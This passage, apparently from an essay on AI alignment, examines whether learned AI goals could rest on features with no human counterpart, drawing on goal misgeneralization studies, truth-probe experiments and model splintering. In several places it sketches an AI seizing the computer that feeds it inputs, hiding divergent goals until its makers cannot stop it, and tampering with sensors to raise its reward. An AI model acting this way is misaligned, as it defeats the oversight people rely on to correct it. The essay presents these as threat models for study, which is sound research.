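If a goal concept were fractured, a system might have one piece of "harm" for medical questions, another for computer code and a third for stories. People could find a feature that tracks harm in medical questions and label it "harm", but they would have described only part of the goal. Outside the familiar topics, the pieces could conflict, and no short statement would cover them all. Studies of emergent misalignment found something somewhat similar, with separate directions for bad medical advice and insecure code, though these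 directions concern changes produced by brief harmful training.

The evidence for the hypothesis is limited. These networks are tiny, and each had to produce only one image, so nothing rewarded it for handling mouths in general. A model that writes about millions of faces would benefit far more from a single reusable concept. Steering experiments also show that some features in large language models work across many topics. The study does show that a network can produce even perfect outputs with an internal organization that people would find very hard to describe.

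### Whether such a goal could be pursued

A goal spread over thousands of weak features can still be coherent enough for a system to pursue, because the features combine into a single score that ranks all outcomes consistently. A search can raise that score without understanding the individual features, by finding which small changes increase it. The researchers used this method to turn noise into images that models score higher than any photograph.

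Larger models make more consistent choices, but this is little evidence either way. In the example, a utility function containing only h would predict a system's choices between ordinary outcomes almost perfectly, so we can't learn anything about the weak features from a good fit.

Real preferences might be more complicated than a weighted sum of features. The weight of one feature could depend on the context, which could lead a system to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some writers, including Yudkowsky, expect powerful AIs to eliminate such cycles because an agent with them can lose resources by trading in circles. Carlsmith doubts that such arguments reveal much about real systems. He points out that the losses may be small and that qualities such as energy and charm do more for a person's success than perfect consistency. If he is right, a system could keep many weak and partly conflicting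 tendencies for a long time. It would then have no settled goal, but it would also be less likely to push the weak features to their extremes.

Distance in space or time is a more serious obstacle to goals built on features with no human counterpart. To bring about an outcome next year, a system must predict how its actions will affect that outcome. Fine patterns in pixels rarely allow such predictions, because a change in the light or a slight movement of the camera destroys them. According to Wentworth's theory, people and machines should share the information that survives over long distances and times, so goals about the distant future should depend more on familiar concepts.

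This protection is weaker when a system can control its own inputs. It could plan in familiar terms, such as gaining access to the computer that supplies its images, and produce the fragile pattern at the last step. It would then not have to arrange distant events so that the pattern survived until the camera recorded it. People watching could understand the plan to take control of the computer, but the resulting image would look like static to them.

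## Features that coincide in training and separate later

Some goals look human in training because their non-human part is too weak to notice. Others may look human because two features have gone together in every situation so far, so nobody can tell which one the goal depends on. In that case the non-human part could be strong, or even be the entire goal.

### One reward, many goals

Suppose that features A and B have the same value on every training input, and consider the goal

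G = aA + (1 − a)B,

where a can be any number. Whenever A = B, G equals A too, whatever a is. Every goal in this family therefore earns the same reward, and more training on the same kind of input cannot favor one over another. The number a can even be negative. If a = −1, then G = 2B − A, and the system works against A wherever the two features differ.

Behavior reveals *a* only in situations where A and B differ. In those situations, G − B = *a*(A − B), so one precise measurement would be enough to find *a*, but someone has to think of such a situation first.

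Any particular network still has a definite value of a, which depends on things other than the rewards, such as the network's starting weights and how strongly it already represents each feature. In the toy calculation with features of strength 3 and 1, gradient descent reached a = 0.9. With n coinciding features instead of two, the rewards leave n − 1 numbers undetermined.

Features that almost always coincide are nearly as bad. Suppose A and B are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and disagree on a fraction p of the training inputs. If a network fits a weighted sum of the two to the rewards by gradient descent on the squared error, it learns what they have in common (1 − p)/p times as fast as it learns how they differ. If they disagree on 2% of inputs, the difference takes 49 times as long to learn. If they disagree on one input in a million, it takes about a million times as long, and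 developers will probably have stopped training by then.

In 2020 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong described a general form of this problem under the name "model splintering". A model splinters when concepts that worked in one model of the world break down in the move to another, often because properties that used to go together no longer do. One of his examples concerns a machine that sorts two kinds of object. "Rubes" are red, smooth, dark cubes, and "bleggs" are blue, furry eggs that glow. The human supervisor sorts by color alone, but the machine registers all four properties and might learn the score

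cube + 0.5 × smooth + 0.5 × dark − red,

where each property counts as 1 if the object has it and 0 if not. Every rube scores 1 and every blegg scores 0, so the machine sorts perfectly, although it counts redness against an object. If it tried to maximize this score, it would make smooth, dark, blue cubes, which score 2. Showing it only an object's color would not expose the problem, because it could infer the other properties from the color and still sort correctly.

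The features that make up a human concept can also separate. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honor. Honor seemed to be one thing to people who lived by it, but it included reputation, chastity, personal integrity and readiness for revenge, which do not always go together. We could state the AI's goal today whichever of these it pursued, though Homer might have denied that the goal was honor.

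Two things can pull coinciding features apart. A system may replace its ontology, as de Blanc's agent did when its corridor turned out to have five locations. Or it may keep its concepts and meet new kinds of object. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs can sort them by color, and it fails on the first white cat without any change to its concepts. (Neither has anything to do with features that divide when a sparse autoencoder is allowed a longer list.)

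### The coin and the right-hand end

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of split in trained agents. Its best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places after training, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

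The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin may have had a little weight in its goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, compared a trained agent with a program that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and according to the study, the whole difference plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

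With a little variety in training, the agent missed the coin much less often, even when just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in or near the upper right corner, and it kept using the location as a proxy until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

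"Go to the right-hand end" is also ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall there or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward, and the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to those estimates. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being near the wall, which are two different proxies for the coin.

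Going right may have been a goal or only a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose calling behavior goal-directed if a system pursuing some reward would be more likely to produce it than one following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and about 0.07 for a path where the agent got stuck. The test requires too much computation to use in complex environments.

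Nobody intended the goals these agents learned, but none of them is alien by the standard of expressibility. "Coin" and "right-hand end" are both human concepts, and "it goes to the right-hand end" is a short and accurate description. The goals in the team's other experiments are just as easy to describe. An agent that had learned to find yellow diagonal lines was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests, collected far more keys than it could use.

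This is only weak evidence that AIs generally end up with expressible goals when features that coincided in training separate later. The researchers chose which features would coincide when they designed the environments, and they could choose only features they had thought of.

### When one of the features has no name

A split produces an alien goal only if the goal gives substantial weight to a feature with no human counterpart. Suppose A is "dog" and B is one of the faint pixel patterns that image classifiers use to recognize dogs. If the two always occurred together in training, the system's goal could depend entirely on B. Its choices in training would then look the same as if the goal depended on "dog", even though "dog" accounted for none of them. In the example with 10,000 weak features, by contrast, the human feature accounted for nearly all of the system's choices in training.

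People can test whether A matters without knowing anything about B. Moving the coin separates it from the right-hand end, the wall, and every other property of the end of a level, including any that nobody has a word for. If the agent's behavior doesn't follow the coin, its goal must depend on something else, but this test doesn't identify what. The permeable-wall test could identify it because the researchers already had the concepts "right" and "wall" and wanted to know which applied. If the feature had no human counterpart, they would have learned that their description was wrong without having a better one.

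The labels that people give to internal features have the same weakness. Suppose researchers decide that a feature detects pandas by their white body fur and black arm fur. This label might match the feature on every training picture and still be wrong about new ones. Armstrong suggests giving the system many examples of what the label covers, so that it can warn people when the feature and the label stop matching. People would still have to find a better label.

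### Does "true" hold together?

In these examples, A and B were different features from the start. People may also mistake several features for one when they coincide in familiar cases. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely for truth. Many studies have found that a simple classifier, or probe, can predict from a language model's internal activity whether a statement in the model's input is true.

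Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether this still works when the wording becomes unusual. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, negated them, reordered their words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how much each version differed from the training text by how low a probability the model gave it. They scored the probe on each version by the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

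With ordinary wording, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. Scores fell as the text became stranger, in all four model families and with all three methods of detecting truth. They fell about as fast on questions the model answered correctly as on the full set. The researchers trained a new probe for each altered version, so the decline isn't just due to an old probe failing to transfer.

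It is less clear whether the concept of truth itself broke down. A model may be unable to work out what a badly garbled sentence says, and so be unable to judge whether it is true. Negation fits this explanation, since it reverses whether a statement is true but leaves the wording ordinary, and it did not lower one probe's scores. Translation fits less well, because it lowered the scores even though the model found the translated text no more improbable. Errors in the machine translation may have contributed, however. The effect of scale is also mixed. Probe scores fell much more steeply in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in smaller ones, but when asked directly whether a statement was true, larger models declined slightly less.

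If a system's goal were to say only true things, a truth feature that faded in this way would give it little guidance about strangely worded statements, but would not direct it toward something else.

A feature that reverses is more troubling. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3, a language model from Google, yes-or-no questions with each of the possible answers. They found a direction in its activity that separated factual answers from non-factual ones, then measured the margin

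margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

where φ is how factual an answer looks along that direction, and the sum covers all the questions q. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. The margin became negative, so wrong answers now looked more factual than right ones.

The simplest explanation is that the direction represented "the answer I am supposed to give". Developers train models to answer factually, so in ordinary use that feature coincides with "the true answer", but on opposite day the two differ. Lampinen and colleagues therefore looked for a new direction that had to separate true from false in both ordinary and opposite-day examples. This is like moving the coin in some of the training levels.

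The new direction was still unstable. The researchers replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, and another in which an AI talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but turned negative for questions related to the conversation. The same thing happened when Gemma itself took part in the conversation about consciousness. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth. A science fiction story, clearly presented as a story, had a much weaker effect.

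The researchers think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests. The direction might then track something like "true for the character who is speaking", which people can easily express. People also chose this direction because it fit their examples, so the model could have another feature that represents truth more consistently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) notes that kinds of truth missing from its data may lie in different parts of a model's activation space. Altering the truth directions found in that study mostly changed the model's confidence and did not reliably change its answers. A direction that people can read as "true" may therefore account for only a small part of the model's behavior.

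It is hard to state a model's goal because a label can be right at the start of a conversation and wrong twenty messages later. Lampinen and colleagues also found that adding the same direction to the model's activity could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

### Orbits without gravity

A system can also predict its training data almost perfectly without having the human concept that explains the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

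Newton explained such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r².

If the network had found something like this force, a few examples should be enough to teach it to report the force. The researchers trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three did not include distance. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

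These formulas are weak evidence of alien concepts inside the network, because a program that searches for formulas will return one for almost any set of numbers, and these numbers were bad predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on a collection of rules of thumb, each of which worked for some of the data. A goal about "force" in such a network would not be based on a single concept, and people could not state it as one law.

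The same researchers also studied networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. These networks usually predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which exactly the same moves were legal. Its original training had only required it to predict which moves could come next, so it tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as the same. The phrase "any board with these legal moves" describes this category well, but a goal based on it would be satisfied by boards that a player considers quite different.

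Later work suggests that the failure with orbits came from particular design choices. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. Its designers had cut each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network had no information about which symbols were neighbors. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, it had only a rough map of space, in which the points on a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, it couldn't work out the distances it needed to calculate the force.

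Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points had similar representations from the start. They also added noise to its input positions during training, which kept small errors from building up as it predicted one step after another. With these two changes, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's past path and continue along it, much as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the last few positions, it represented the gravitational force, as in Newton's theory.

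This data had one planet and one sun, so an ellipse and a force both fit every orbit in it. If a second star passed by, the force on the planet would change and the old ellipse would no longer describe its path. The network learned one concept or the other depending on how much of the planet's past path it was given. This is a problem for premise 1, since capable learners with the same data did not automatically converge on the same concept. But humans have both concepts, and the natural abstraction hypothesis can accommodate both, since any stretch of an undisturbed orbit is enough to recover the ellipse.

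The researchers also knew the answer in advance. They shortened the network's memory because, under Newton's law, a planet's next position depends only on its previous two. They argue that this assumption is simple and general. It probably is, but someone studying an unknown system would not know which simple assumption to make.

### The absent overseer

The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* includes a thought experiment in which the natural abstraction hypothesis fails completely. In it, an AI has enough computing power to model the whole world as quantum fields. People ask it to improve a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. During training, an overseer is present, and the AI gets rewards for actions the overseer approves of. It has no concept of a person or of approval, but it can predict the sounds the overseer will make, since those are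 also patterns in the fields. As long as the overseer is there, it gets every prediction right.

Once the AI is in use, nobody oversees most of its actions. Whether people would approve of an action is then a question about a judgment that no one will make, and the AI's answer depends on what it learned to compute in training. A commenter gives the example of an AI that learned to reproduce a philosopher's opinions. It might have modeled the philosopher's beliefs, in which case it can work out what he would have said. But it might instead have learned to predict the vibrations of the air in one part of his room, or the state of the computer memory that held his writings. All of these gave the same answers in training. After the philosopher has left and someone has cleared the memory, the AI could still try to maximize the function it learned, even if that function describes the air or the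 memory chips, whose states no longer have anything to do with moral philosophy.

Another participant objects that this is an ordinary failure to generalize and has little to do with alien concepts. Machine-learning engineers routinely deal with such failures by testing a model on data it has not seen. A system with familiar concepts could make the same mistake, and one that modeled the world as quantum fields could avoid it. The participant adds that the AI would have practiced inferring people's opinions from the fields throughout training, and that if it did worse on data from after training, its developers would notice and have a financial reason to fix it.

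The commenter replies that the usual tests would miss the problem. Engineers normally take their test data from the same source as the training data, so the same coincidences hold in both. Collecting new data later would not be enough either, because in the cases that matter the overseer never makes a judgment, so there is nothing to compare the AI's answer with. The AI's concepts affect which stand-in it is likely to learn. For a system that thinks in terms of people and beliefs, "what the philosopher thinks" is a simpler idea than the vibrations in one region of air, but the reverse may be true for a system that thinks in terms of fields. If training favors simple solutions, the two systems will tend to generalize differently from the same rewards.

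CoinRun shows that a system can fail in this way with familiar features, so the failure alone isn't evidence of alien concepts. Variety in training would also rule out many of the stand-ins. An AI that learned from thousands of people in different rooms could not rely on the air in one room, just as the CoinRun agent could not rely on the right-hand end once the coins were moved during training. But variety can only rule out coincidences that fail somewhere in the training data. Every judgment in the data was made by someone, so no amount of such data shows what the AI will compute when no one makes a judgment.

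The thought experiment is deliberately extreme, and no one could run such a model of a person. Language models learn by predicting human writing, and representing people and their beliefs directly should help them do that. The example also assumes that nobody is checking on the AI, while the objector thinks someone always could. People may be able to check a few important decisions, but hardly every answer that a widely used system gives.

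Even where people can test an AI in new situations, they may not learn much. In the world Wentworth describes, where natural abstraction fails, a capable AI would know that its goal will separate from its makers' goal in such situations. It would then have a reason to hide this until its makers could no longer stop it. Such a test would work only if the AI could not tell that it was a test.

### Why natural latents should resist splitting

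The coin and the right-hand end coincided because someone had put them in the same place. Other features, like the temperatures at the two ends of a closed box of gas, coincide because of how the world works, and they continue to coincide long after training.

A natural latent is recoverable from each of several parts of the world, so it gives a system many features that coincide for this kind of reason. Suppose that L is the latent and that part i gives the reading Fᵢ = L + eᵢ, where eᵢ is a small error. As before, training leaves the weights open, and the goal could be any combination of the readings whose weights add up to 1. But now

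Σ aᵢFᵢ = L + Σ aᵢeᵢ.

Training still does not determine the weights, but if the errors are small, the goal is approximately L whatever the weights are, unless they are huge numbers of opposite sign that cancel. "It wants the gas to be warm" would be about equally accurate whether the system relied on one thermometer or a thousand.

This argument also requires the errors to stay small in new situations. They can stay small even far from the training data. A system that learned about temperature in kitchens could apply the concept to the atmosphere of another planet, as long as neighboring regions of gas there still share a temperature. The argument no longer applies when something breaks the redundancy. If someone puts an insulating wall across the middle of the box and heats one side, the two thermometers give different readings, the box no longer has a single temperature, and it matters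 again which thermometer the system relied on.

The system itself may break the correlation between features. Suppose its goal depends entirely on one thermometer out of a hundred. In training, when the system could only turn the heating up or down, all hundred readings rose and fell together. If it later gets hold of a lighter, the easiest way to achieve its goal is to hold the flame under that one thermometer. In a similar example from Armstrong, an AI gets its rewards from thousands of carbon dioxide detectors all over the Earth. The detectors are an extremely redundant measure of the gas in the atmosphere until the AI finds a way to alter all their signals at once. Redundancy protects against accidents that affect a few parts, but it is much less useful against a system that is searching for the easiest way to raise a number.

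New technology can also separate features that have occurred together for all of human history, as it did with the signs of being alive in cases like Terri Schiavo's. People had words for breathing, a heartbeat and a working brain, so they could argue about which mattered. An AI's concept of "alive" might include these three signs and a fourth that people have never noticed, such as some regularity in how living bodies move. A goal based on that concept would become alien only if the AI relied heavily on the fourth sign and then met, or made, something with that sign and none of the others.
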